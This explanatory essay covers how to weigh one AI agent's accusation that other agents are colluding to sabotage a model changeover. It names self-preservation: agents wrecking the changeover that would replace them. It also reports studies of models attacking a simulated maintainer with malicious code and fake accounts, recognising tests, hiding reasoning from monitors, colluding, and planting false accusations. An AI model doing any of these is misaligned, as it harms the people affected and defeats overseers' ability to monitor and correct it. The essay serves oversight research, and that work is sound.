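The agent's written reasoning may not contain a plan she would recognise either. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed that the project had a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that an AI ran the project, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every one they observed favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to carry on. Mythos 5 gave more of them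 than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An agent that wrecked the changeover might also leave harm out of its reasoning and write that it was fixing a fault in the new model's settings. The engineer should therefore compare the agent's reasons with what the agent could see at the time. If it keeps finding faults that aren't there, and only in changes that would replace it, that pattern is evidence that it wants the changeover to fail, even if it never writes so.

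Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see whether the behaviour was unusual. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer.

A low rate did not always reflect restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was practical obstacles. Opus 5, at 1%, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. If the test agent lets a staged changeover go through, the engineer should check whether the agent had an easy way to stop it, because a test that makes sabotage difficult can clear an agent that only lacked the opportunity.

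### When the accused recognise the test

Some of the models with low attack rates may also have realised they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less but considered the possibility of a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become safer or just better at recognising tests.

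Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's later work, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that suspects a test may still behave normally. But a count based on written reasoning can also be too low. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the translation tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down.

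Suppose a disloyal agent would sabotage 60% of the changeovers it takes to be real and none that it recognises as staged, while an innocent agent never sabotages anything. The engineer stages 10 changeovers and sees no sabotage. How far this clears the agent depends on how often it recognised the test:

| Chance that a disloyal agent recognises each test | Chance of 10 clean runs if it is disloyal | Effect on the odds that it is disloyal |
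|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | Almost eliminates them |
| 90% | 54% | Cuts them by about half |
| 100% | 100% | None |

The middle row assumes that the agent recognises each test independently. If the tests share a telltale feature, it will probably recognise all of them or none. If there is a 90% chance that it recognises all 10, the clean runs cut the odds by only about a tenth. More runs of the same test would not help, so the engineer would do better to find and remove the feature.

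One remedy is to build tests from the company's own records. She could take a real changeover from last year, restore the files as they were and change only the name of the model due for replacement. She could also ask the supplier to check the agent's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test without saying so, and discount the runs where they appear.

Sabotage in a test is more informative than good behaviour, but an agent that thinks the situation is unreal might do things it would not do at work. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of the exercises that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating misconduct in tests as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real people. Experts whom the UK institute interviewed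 disagreed about whether evidence from staged temptations is very informative. In the engineer's case, comparing the staged changeovers is more useful than the raw rate of sabotage, because a belief that nothing is real would not explain why the agent spoils only the changeovers that would replace it.

### What monitoring can still reveal

If the engineer doubts her staged tests, she could watch the accused agents at work and read their reasoning until the changeover. This method is also becoming less reliable. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report the UK institute published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that current methods depend on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode. One is that models reason in readable text. Another is that they store memories and communicate in text, which may not last if developers adopt other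 formats. An agreement among the accused agents might then leave no readable record.

By December the institute had measured these properties and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. The previous limit among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at keeping their reasoning or actions from alerting a monitor. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

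The developers report the same trend. OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. An agent might therefore plan something short, such as approving one faulty change on the day of the changeover, without ever writing the plan down, but a six-week campaign of sabotage would be harder to carry out without written reasoning.

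Reading internal activity is the obvious substitute. Anthropic's interpretability team, which Lindsey leads, previously aimed for a full account of how models work but now concentrates on uses that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The engineer should likewise treat a supplier's reading of the review agent's internal activity as a reason to run a particular test, not as grounds for shutting the agent down.

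### A plan that no single agent holds

These methods all examine one agent at a time, but the accusation is about a group. The review agent might habitually approve the test agent's changes quickly, the test agent might skip slow tests before a deadline, and the release agent might install anything both have passed. Together they could ruin the changeover, although an audit of each agent would find only a bad habit. The bug-fixer might have seen the result and called it a plot. A real coalition could also divide its work this way, so that no member knew enough to reveal the whole plan.

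One response is to read several agents' internal activity together. Rose and colleagues call this multi-agent interpretability and intend it to supplement reading transcripts. Their probes, described earlier, worked less well on groups that nobody had told to collude.

A second approach, which Mohsin and Rahman also tested, flags an agent whose internal activity drifts away from that of normal agents, so it requires a normal group for comparison. If the engineer compared the three accused agents only with one another, the test might miss a bloc that included all three. It might also flag an innocent agent with an unusual job.

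Mohsin and Rahman found that an agent that refused an invitation can look like one that accepted, which also limits what probes can prove. In some of their experiments, though, probes picked out agents from messages written before those agents had said anything suspicious in public. Probes might therefore give an early warning, if the engineer can rule out that the probes are responding only to the invitation.

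Neither method would detect a plan that exists only in how the agents' habits combine. To look for one, she can swap out members of the group and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a staged changeover fails in 20 of 50 runs with all three accused agents, but in only 2 of 50 when she replaces any one of them with an unrelated model. The failure then depends on the combination, so tests of each agent alone would have missed it. The bug-fixer's accusation is useful here even if its story is wrong, because it names one group to test. With 30 agents, there are 4,060 possible groups of three, far too many to test this way.

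The swaps would not show whether the three had an agreement, since the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied kept prices high together without one. To investigate that, she could put the original three back and reword or block the messages between them. If the failures drop from 20 to 2, the agents are coordinating through those messages. If the changeover still fails 20 times, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in habits they learned from the same training or in a channel she hasn't found.

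## Combining the evidence from one accuser or several

By this stage the engineer may have a statement, some decoded notes, a lie-detector result and a few dozen staged changeovers. To combine them, she multiplies the starting odds that a bloc exists by a likelihood ratio for each, without counting any information twice. The numbers below are invented.

### From one report to a probability

Suppose there is a 2% chance that some of the company's agents form a bloc in a given year. If they do, there is a 30% chance that an agent reports it. If they don't, there is still a 3% chance that an agent reports a bloc, because it is lying or mistaken.

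Among 10,000 companies like this, 200 have a bloc, and 60 of those receive a report. Of the 9,800 without a bloc, 294 also receive a report. So 60 of the 354 reports are true, and the bug-fixing agent's accusation raises the chance of a bloc from 2% to about 17%. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.03 = 10, which multiplies the engineer's odds from about 0.02 to 0.20.

If the company offers a careless reward that raises the rate of false reports from 3% to 15% but leaves the rate of true reports at 30%, the same accusation raises the chance of a bloc to only about 4%.

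Later evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. Suppose the engineer finds hidden blank spaces in a file. If the accuser could not edit the file, the ratio is 30, as before, and the chance rises from 17% to 86%. If the accuser could edit it, the ratio is 1.5 and the chance rises only to 23%. Even at 86%, the engineer would need further evidence with a ratio of about 3.3 to reach odds of 20 to 1.

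The table shows what happens to the 17% when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Lower value | Chance of a bloc | Higher value | Chance of a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of a bloc (2%) | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 71% |
| Chance of a report if there is a bloc (30%) | 3% | 2% | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of a report if there is no bloc (3%) | 0.3% | 67% | 30% | 2% |

The prior and the rate of false reports matter most. Increases in the rate of true reports matter less, because that rate cannot exceed 100%. The false-report rate deserves more of the engineer's time than the prior does, because she can measure it by replaying innocent situations and lower it by changing the terms.

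That rate also depends on how many agents the company runs. If each of 30 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a false report in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. With 300 agents it is about 26%, so a single report would be very weak evidence unless true reports also became more common.

The choice of target also matters. Suppose ten groups of agents could plausibly form a bloc, each with a 0.2% chance. If a false accuser would pick a group at random, the chance that the accused group is guilty is still about 17% after the report. But if the bug-fixer had a grudge and would have named these three anyway, the chance is only about 2%. So the engineer should ask whom the bug-fixer would have accused if it were lying.

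### Defending a prior when nobody has confirmed a bloc

The 2% is hard to justify because nobody has a record of past blocs to count. The lack of a confirmed case shows that blocs are rare only if people have looked for them. If investigators had thoroughly examined 150 comparable groups of agents and found no bloc, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases) would put the rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. If their methods missed half of all blocs, the limit would be about 4%.

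The engineer could also break the event into steps. She might estimate a 40% chance that her agents would be willing to coordinate secretly, a 25% chance that willing agents would find a channel nobody notices, and a 20% chance that they would then keep it going for six weeks. Multiplying these gives 2%. The experiments on secret tools provide some evidence about the first step, since most models accepted a channel when a researcher offered one. There is much less evidence about the other two.

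Neither method produces a prior that a sceptical colleague would have to accept, so the engineer should also check whether each decision is the same across the whole range of reasonable priors. If it is, nobody has to settle on one. The accusation and the blank spaces together have a likelihood ratio of 300 if the accuser could not edit the file. A colleague who started at 0.5% would end at 60%, and one who started at 5% would end at 94%. They would disagree about whether to shut the three agents down, but both would want to continue the investigation.

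She should write the range down before the first accusation arrives, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a prior that gives the answer she already expects.

### Why a second report may add little

*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, explains why it is natural to believe two strangers who tell the same odd story. If both were lying, they would be unlikely to invent it independently. The right calculation compares how probable the two reports are together under each explanation. This amounts to multiplying the first report's ratio by a second ratio, which compares how probable the second report is under each explanation *given that the first has been made*.

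That condition makes a great deal of difference for AI agents:

| Source of the second report | Chance of it after a true first report | Chance of it after a false first report | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a bloc after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unconnected witness | 30% | 3% | 10 | 67% |
| A different model with some of the same weaknesses | 30% | 15% | 2 | 29% |
| A copy of the accuser | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | 20% |

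Copies of the same model are the clearest example of accusers that aren't independent, because whatever led one to make a false report will probably affect the other. Different models can also learn the same mistake from similar training data. Agents at one company often read the same files, so one misleading entry can deceive several of them. They can also tell one another what to think.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer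 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Different brand names are therefore poor evidence that two witnesses are independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher rate. Models that missed a legal question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

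The size of the loss is easier to see as an *effective number* of witnesses. For k witnesses whose errors have an average correlation r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0, nine witnesses count as nine independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. No number of similar models would count as more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

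Newer models are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on the main test, but their errors were correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

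Retraining a model doesn't produce an independent witness either. Two versions that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models in the same comparison averaged 0.24. Mixing leading models with smaller open ones did help, since the error correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so the engineer would gain independence but lose accuracy.

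These studies measured errors on questions with known answers. Nobody seems to have measured how often different models falsely accuse the same agent. The engineer could measure this by giving several models the same innocent files and counting how often their false reports coincide. The resulting rate could then replace the invented 15% in the table.

Matching details from several agents are weaker evidence than matching details from several people, because models can invent things in similar ways. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave 14 models programming tasks in the language Rust and looked for references to software libraries that do not exist. Models from different families invented libraries at similar rates, and the inventions followed four recurring patterns. Similar rates don't prove that the models invented the same names, but recurring patterns make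 matching inventions more likely. If two agents say the notes are in the configuration file, they may only have guessed the same obvious place.

### One source behind several witnesses

A single agent can also create false witnesses. If the bug-fixer has permission to start other agents, it could start five and give each a memory of the bloc. It could also write the story into a shared document and wait for others to repeat it. This kind of deception is plausible, since Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

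The engineer should therefore count separate observations, not the number of agents reporting them. If five agents all read the same note, their reports count as one observation, much as Curveball's repeated reports all came from one man.

Complete agreement among witnesses can even weaken the evidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They added a small chance that the line-up is faulty, for example because the suspect looks conspicuous, in which case 90% of witnesses choose him whether or not he is guilty. If the chance of guilt starts at 50% and one line-up in 100 is faulty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. If one line-up in 10,000 is faulty, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

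The effect is stronger in the engineer's case because she starts from only 2%. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has planted a false note in the memory that all the agents share, whether or not a bloc exists, and that 90% of agents that read such a note report a bloc. She asks several agents, and every one of them reports it:

| Agents asked, all reporting a bloc | Chance of a bloc if no note could be planted | Chance of a bloc with a 1% chance of a planted note |
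|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 5 | More than 99% | 3% |

Honest agents would often miss a real bloc, so accusations from all five agents are more typical of a note planted in their shared memory. Asking a sixth agent with the same memory would make matters worse. The investigator needs either an agent that has never had access to that memory but could have noticed the bloc some other way, or a record that shows who wrote the note.

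### How severe punishment can weaken accusations

So far the chance of a report has been fixed, but in practice it may depend on what witnesses expect one another to do and on how the suspect behaves in response. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models this for offences such as workplace abuse, which often leave no hard evidence.

In their model, a suspect has several chances to offend, and a different witness observes each one. The witnesses then decide at the same time whether to accuse. They want a guilty suspect punished, but a witness who accuses suffers retaliation if the suspect is acquitted. Each also has a private reason, such as friendship or a grudge, to want the suspect acquitted or convicted. A judge convicts if the accusations make it probable enough that the suspect committed *at least one* offence.

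With two witnesses and a very severe punishment, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The judge convicts only if both witnesses accuse. If one accusation could be enough, two would make conviction certain, and the suspect would never dare to offend. But then the judge would have no reason to believe any accusation.
2. Since one accusation is harmless, the suspect commits at most one offence.
3. A witness who has seen an offence therefore expects that the other has seen nothing and will probably stay silent. Accusing alone would bring retaliation for no result, so the witness hesitates.
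4. A witness who has seen nothing thinks it more likely that the other has seen an offence and will accuse. A false accusation, perhaps from a grudge, is then more likely to succeed.

As the punishment grows, true accusations become less likely and false ones more likely, until the two are almost equally probable. The likelihood ratio of even two accusations together approaches 1. Deterrence also collapses, because the suspect has little to fear from reports that carry almost no information. With a single witness, by contrast, a severe punishment makes the accusation very informative and offences very rare.

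Adding witnesses does not help. Pei and Strulovici show that conviction then requires all of them to accuse, and that their combined accusations become less informative as their number grows. Each witness becomes more likely to accuse, so the problem is extra false accusations rather than witnesses relying on others to accuse.

The extreme result depends on nearly every suspect being willing to offend if it pays. If half of all suspects never would, and the judge requires 95% certainty, every willing suspect still offends, but two accusations together are useful evidence. Their ratio is 19, which is just enough to convict.

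### Remedies and their costs

Pei and Strulovici's main remedy is to judge each charge separately, asking whether the suspect committed that particular offence rather than whether the suspect probably committed some offence. One accusation can then matter on its own, so witnesses don't need to guess what others will do, and a severe punishment again makes accusations informative.

This rule leads to some strange verdicts. Suppose a suspect has almost certainly committed one of two offences, with a 49.5% chance for each. If conviction requires a probability above 50%, the judge must acquit this suspect but convict another who has a 51% chance of having committed a single offence. A judge would find it hard to keep to the rule in such cases.

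A milder punishment can also work. At some intermediate levels, a single accusation can lead to a conviction, so a suspect who offends may as well do so repeatedly. A witness who has seen an offence can then expect the other witness to support the accusation. Fewer suspects offend, but those who offend have more victims. The right level of punishment is also hard to find.

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, an earlier draft (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), considers two more remedies: reducing the number of people over whom a suspect has power, and rewarding a witness who accuses alone to make up for the retaliation. The reward costs money, though, and gives the suspect and the witness a reason to collude to collect it. Funding it with fines on the other witnesses doesn't help much, because anyone who expects another witness to accuse the suspect will then join in to avoid the fine. Peer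 prediction, which pays agents for matching reports, gives them a similar reason to follow one another.

### Which of these assumptions hold for AI agents

The model does not fit the bug-fixer's story very well. In the model, each witness sees a separate offence, while the three accused agents and the bug-fixer would all know about one shared agreement. If one member has seen the notes, the others probably have too, so a witness among them has no reason to fear being the only one with something to report.

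The fit is closer for a bloc that recruits. If it knows that the company ignores lone accusers, it can approach one outsider at a time. An agent that refuses would then be the only one to have received an invitation, like the witness in step 3.

If the company takes an accuser's reporting deposit whenever the engineer rejects its report, the accuser is in much the same position as a witness who faces retaliation when the suspect goes free. This is useful when one report can succeed by itself, because in the model the risk of losing something if the accusation fails makes a lone witness credible. If two agents must accuse, however, the rule would discourage an agent that has seen something no other agent has. The company should therefore let the first specific report start an investigation rather than require two accusers. Taking the deposit only when later evidence proves a report false would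 be safer for honest accusers, although Pei and Strulovici find that such a penalty does not solve the problem when the punishment is very severe.

AI agents might have one advantage over people. If training has given a model a strong preference for telling the truth, it may report what it saw regardless of what it expects others to do. But the preference has to be strong compared with the loss from a failed accusation. With two witnesses and a 95% standard, each accusation has a ratio of at most about 1.1 if the preference is one-tenth as large as that loss, and only about 2.2 if it is half as large.

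Other assumptions in the model are doubtful. The witnesses' grudges are independent, but copies of one agent would have the same grudge. The witnesses also decide without talking to one another, whereas agents at work can exchange messages. The judge has only testimony, while the engineer also has logs and tests. The model is most relevant to claims she cannot check any other way, such as what the three agents intend. Even then, she should ask about one specific act at a time. One witness can support the claim that the agents mean to block the new model's access on the day of the changeover, while several vague complaints about the same agents may create an impression of guilt without making any particular act probable.

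### What the timing of a report reveals

Lee and Suen (2018), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, ask whether it matters who speaks first. In one example of their two-period model, a guilty person has a 30% chance of harming someone in each period, and an innocent person has a 10% chance of meeting a libeller, someone with a grudge who may make a false accusation. Victims and libellers gain the same from an arrest and face the same range of downsides from speaking out. The police make an arrest only after two reports.

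The one difference is that a victim has more reason than a libeller to expect that someone else can confirm the story. A victim therefore gains more from going first, because it may encourage another victim to come forward. In the example, about 22% of victims report at once, compared with 8% of libellers. The rest wait to see whether someone else goes first.

This gives different patterns of reports different likelihood ratios:

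| Reports | Likelihood ratio for guilt |
|---|---|
| One prompt report so far | 7.2 |
| One prompt report, then nothing in the next period | 6.3 |
| One prompt report, then a delayed report of an earlier offence | 20.5 |
| Two prompt reports | About 24 |

If everyone reported at once, two reports would have a ratio of only 9. The rest of the ratio comes from the first accuser's willingness to go first. A delayed report is slightly less credible because false accusers are more likely to have waited, but the difference is small, and it would be wrong to dismiss a witness just for coming second.

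The advantage of going first disappears if a single report is enough for an arrest. Victims then have more reason than libellers to leave reporting to someone else, and one report has a ratio below 3. This counts against the advice to avoid a two-accuser rule. The engineer can address both concerns by letting one report start an investigation but requiring independent evidence before she acts against the accused.

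An honest AI accuser may not expect more support than a false one. A mistaken agent with ten copies may expect all ten to make the same mistake, and a dishonest agent that can write to the others' memory can arrange its own support. If so, an agent's willingness to go first is no evidence that its accusation is true, and may even be evidence that it is lying. Speaking out may also have no downside for an agent, in which case even one with a weak reason to accuse would not wait for others.

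Timing is also useful to the engineer because her logs can show exactly when each agent reported and what it had read by then. If the test agent confirms the story ten minutes after opening a document that mentions it, the report adds little evidence. If it made the same specific claim before any such document existed, and neither agent had contacted the other, she may be able to give the report a ratio close to that of an unconnected witness. She should also check whether anything else happened just before a report, such as someone announcing a reward or a plan to replace the accuser.

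Lee and Suen discuss Callisto, a system that eight universities had adopted by 2017, which holds an accusation back until a second person names the same offender. Because a sealed report has almost no downside for the person filing it, victims and libellers all file right away, and two matching reports have a ratio of 9 instead of about 24. Sealing therefore loses information when the accusers are people, but with AI agents it probably saves more than it loses, because a visible first report can bias every later one. The company could have agents file sealed reports but let the engineer open each one immediately, so that no report has to wait for a match.

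### When the other alleged members stay silent

The three accused agents have denied the agreement. If they all still deny it when the company offers leniency, how much that helps them depends on how often a guilty member would have confessed. The table starts from the 17% chance after the bug-fixer's report and assumes that innocent agents never confess.

| Chance that a guilty member confesses | Chance of a bloc after three denials, if each decides separately | Chance of a bloc after three denials, if all three always answer alike |
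|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 13% | 16% |
| 60% | 1% | 8% |

Misaligned models never confessed in Pham's test, which suggests that the top row applies. Three copies of one model with the same instructions also belong in the last column, where the second and third denials add no evidence to the first.

Witnesses with something to report may still have reasons to stay silent. In Pei and Strulovici's model, they fear being the only accuser, and when witnesses speak in turn and the first stays silent, the second does too, whatever it has seen. The engineer should therefore not tell one accused agent that the others have denied everything. In Lee and Suen's example, most victims also stay silent, so hearing from none of them lowers the odds of guilt by only slightly more than a tenth.

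The engineer can replace the guesses in the first column with measurements. On an isolated machine, she could set up small blocs of saved copies of the accused agents' models, then question the members separately and offer them the same leniency. She would also need to question innocent copies, because some models confess to things they have not done. If 60 of 100 bloc members confess and almost no innocent copies do, the three accused agents' denials are good evidence in their favour. If no bloc members confess, she should leave the denials out of the calculation.

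## Deciding what to do when the proof is incomplete

After the bug-fixing agent's report, the engineer put the chance of a bloc at about 17%. She may not become much more certain before next month's changeover, so she has to work out which measures make sense at that probability.

### How probable is probable enough

Let p be the probability that the bloc exists, F the cost of taking a measure against innocent agents, and M the cost of leaving a real bloc alone. If she acts, she expects to lose (1 − p) × F. If she does nothing, she expects to lose p × M. Acting is better when

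p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

Suppose that missing a real bloc would do 200 units of harm. Suspending three innocent agents for a few days would do 1 unit, because someone else would have to do their work. Deleting them would do 50, because the company would lose everything they have stored, including anything that might have cleared them. Suspension then makes sense if the probability that the bloc is real is above 1/201, or about 0.5%, and deletion makes sense if it is above 50/250, or 20%. At 17%, she should suspend the agents but not delete them.

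The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in the 1960s. Under his rule, as Koppl (2018) describes it, a court should convict only if the expected harm of an acquittal is greater than its expected benefit. According to *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025), if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the rule requires a 91% probability of guilt.

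Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, argue that a serious accusation doesn't always need proof of that strength, although people often assume it does. They argue that the standard should depend on what the decision does to the accused, not on what they are accused of, and that outside the criminal courts a probability well below 50% can be enough. The 95% threshold used earlier as an example would suit a measure only if using it wrongly were about 20 times as bad as missing a bloc.

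### Comparing deletion with suspension

Kaplan's formula counts only the harm from mistakes. Jellema describes the objection that it should also count the value of correct decisions. Scholars who agree that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal still arrive at standards of proof from 55% to 95%, because they value correct verdicts differently.

The engineer's main question about a correct decision is how much harm it would prevent. If the bloc has a fourth member that the bug-fixer did not name, deleting the other three might prevent only half the damage. The benefit of deletion would then be 100 instead of 200, and the threshold for deletion would rise from 20% to 33%. The threshold for suspension would rise only from 0.5% to 1%.

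The 20% threshold also comes from comparing deletion with doing nothing, although she could suspend the agents instead. Suppose suspension would prevent 90% of the damage. Choosing deletion over suspension would then avoid a further 20 in losses if there is a bloc and add 49 if there isn't, so she should prefer deletion only if the probability of a bloc is above 49/69, or about 71%. The main reason to start with reversible measures that do little harm is that they remove most of the danger, which leaves little for an irreversible measure to prevent.

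Jellema writes about measures against people who may commit a crime in future. The alleged plan to wreck the changeover raises a similar problem, because if the engineer suspends the agents and the changeover goes well, she will not learn whether they would have wrecked it. The staged changeovers on saved copies should therefore continue during a suspension.

### An accuser that can trigger suspensions

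Suspending agents at a 0.5% chance of a bloc gives an accuser a lot of power. In the earlier example, each of ten groups of agents had a 0.2% chance of being a bloc, so an accusation with a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 would be enough to bring one of them to the threshold. Even if the bug-fixer had a grudge and would have named these three agents anyway, the chance of a bloc would be about 2%, four times the threshold.

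Suspending agents after every report is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than 200 wrongful suspensions for each bloc it stops. At the rates assumed earlier, it would cause about five. But that number could rise if an agent learned how easily it could get a rival suspended for a week, because it might then make a false accusation every week.

The bug-fixer could also choose when to make a false accusation. Suppose it is secretly working with the agent that manages passwords, and they need a harmful change to go through on Thursday without a proper review. A false accusation on Wednesday would get the review agent suspended in time. If a wrongful suspension on that day does 60 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for suspending is 60/260, or 23%, and the bug-fixer's report is no longer enough to justify it.

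The company can keep the cost near 1 by having a person or an unrelated model ready to take over a suspended agent's work. It can also hold back risky changes during a suspension. The engineer should demand more evidence from an accuser whose earlier reports led to suspensions but turned out to be wrong.

### Why acting on every report can silence witnesses

The threshold takes the report as given, but the company's response also affects which reports it receives. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), Chassang and Padró i Miquel show how a company that responds too predictably can end up receiving no reports. The final version appeared as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019).

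Their model has three players. The principal wants to stop misconduct but cannot see it. The agent decides whether to misbehave. The monitor sees what the agent does and reports either "corrupt" or "not corrupt" to the principal, without proof. The principal is like the engineer, the agent like the accused and the monitor like a potential accuser.

The principal first commits to a probability of intervening after each message. The agent then decides whether to misbehave, and threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. The agent sees whether the principal intervenes but never sees the message.

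Suppose the principal intervenes after every accusation and never otherwise. An intervention then proves that the monitor talked. If the agent threatens something terrible, the monitor stays silent and no intervention follows. The agent loses nothing by silencing the monitor this way, because it never has to carry out the threat.

If the principal sometimes intervenes when the monitor has reported nothing, an intervention no longer proves that the monitor talked. Silence also protects the monitor less, because the agent must sometimes carry out its threat against a monitor that kept quiet, and doing so hurts the agent too.

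In the example that Chassang and Padró i Miquel plot, misconduct is worth 5 to the agent, and an intervention costs a guilty agent 10 and an honest one nothing. Their formulas put the best policy at intervening after about 50% of accusations and 5% of other messages. A guilty agent then has two options:

- It can let the monitor report. It expects to lose 0.50 × 10 = 5, which cancels its gain.
- It can silence the monitor. The threat this takes would cost the agent about 87 to carry out. It faces an intervention about 5.2% of the time anyway, so it expects to lose 0.052 × (10 + 87), which is also about 5.

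Neither option leaves it better off than behaving honestly, so it has no reason to misbehave.

The monitor keeps reporting because of the ratio between the two intervention rates, here just under 10 to 1, even though the principal ignores half of the accusations. If the principal acted on every accusation, it would have to raise the rate at which it intervenes without one to about 10% to keep the same ratio. When the policy works, all of those interventions fall on honest agents. Chassang and Padró i Miquel allow that a government may still prefer to act on every accusation and accept the extra interventions, because ignoring some might make it look as if it were protecting the corrupt.

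### Getting complaints to flow first

The number of complaints under a single policy is a poor measure of misconduct, because a low number may mean either that agents behave well or that they have silenced the monitors. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise a principal to start by tying its response to complaints loosely enough that monitors begin to complain. They advise intervening more often only after that, raising the rates of intervention with and without a complaint by the same proportion.

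Suppose a company acts on 20% of accusations and in 2% of other cases, and receives complaints about 12% of its teams. It raises the rates to 50% and 5%, and complaints eventually fall to 4% of teams. The ratio between the rates is still 10 to 1, so the new policy gives monitors no new reason to keep quiet, and the fall must come from better behaviour in at least 8% of the teams. If the company had raised only the first rate, the same fall might have meant that more monitors were afraid to speak.

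This holds even if some monitors are malicious and want interventions against honest agents, but only once everyone has adjusted to the new policy. However, vagueness protects malicious monitors as well as honest ones.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel give a historical example. Until 2004, the British panel that checked companies' accounts investigated only after a complaint. It then began examining between 180 and 270 companies a year on its own initiative. Complaints rose from about 4 a year to about 50, perhaps because an investigation was no longer a sign that the company's auditor had reported it. Accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time, so the new policy may not explain the whole increase.

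A randomised experiment provides better evidence. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a phone survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey system automatically recorded a fifth of the answers as complaints, so a leaked complaint would prove little about the person who gave it. Compared with asking directly, reports of threats rose by 45%, of sexual harassment by 271% and of physical harassment by 290%.

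Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody complains falsely, because the stigma is so great. An engineer cannot assume this about AI agents. Chassang and Zehnder tested the same technique in a laboratory (*Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, 2024). They also found that it worked better than direct questions, but false accusations slightly but persistently distorted their estimates.

The engineer would lose too much information if she scrambled the reports themselves. If her system turned a fifth of "no bloc" answers into accusations, the likelihood ratio of a recorded accusation would fall from 10 to about 2. She should read the true reports and make only her visible response partly random.

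### When the accused can guess who talked

Anonymity gives an informant little protection when few others could have made the report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out in a later draft that if two police officers patrol together and one is reported, only the other can have done it. The bug-fixer has the same problem, since it says it belonged to a group of four. If the company suspends the other three, they can easily work out which agent reported them.

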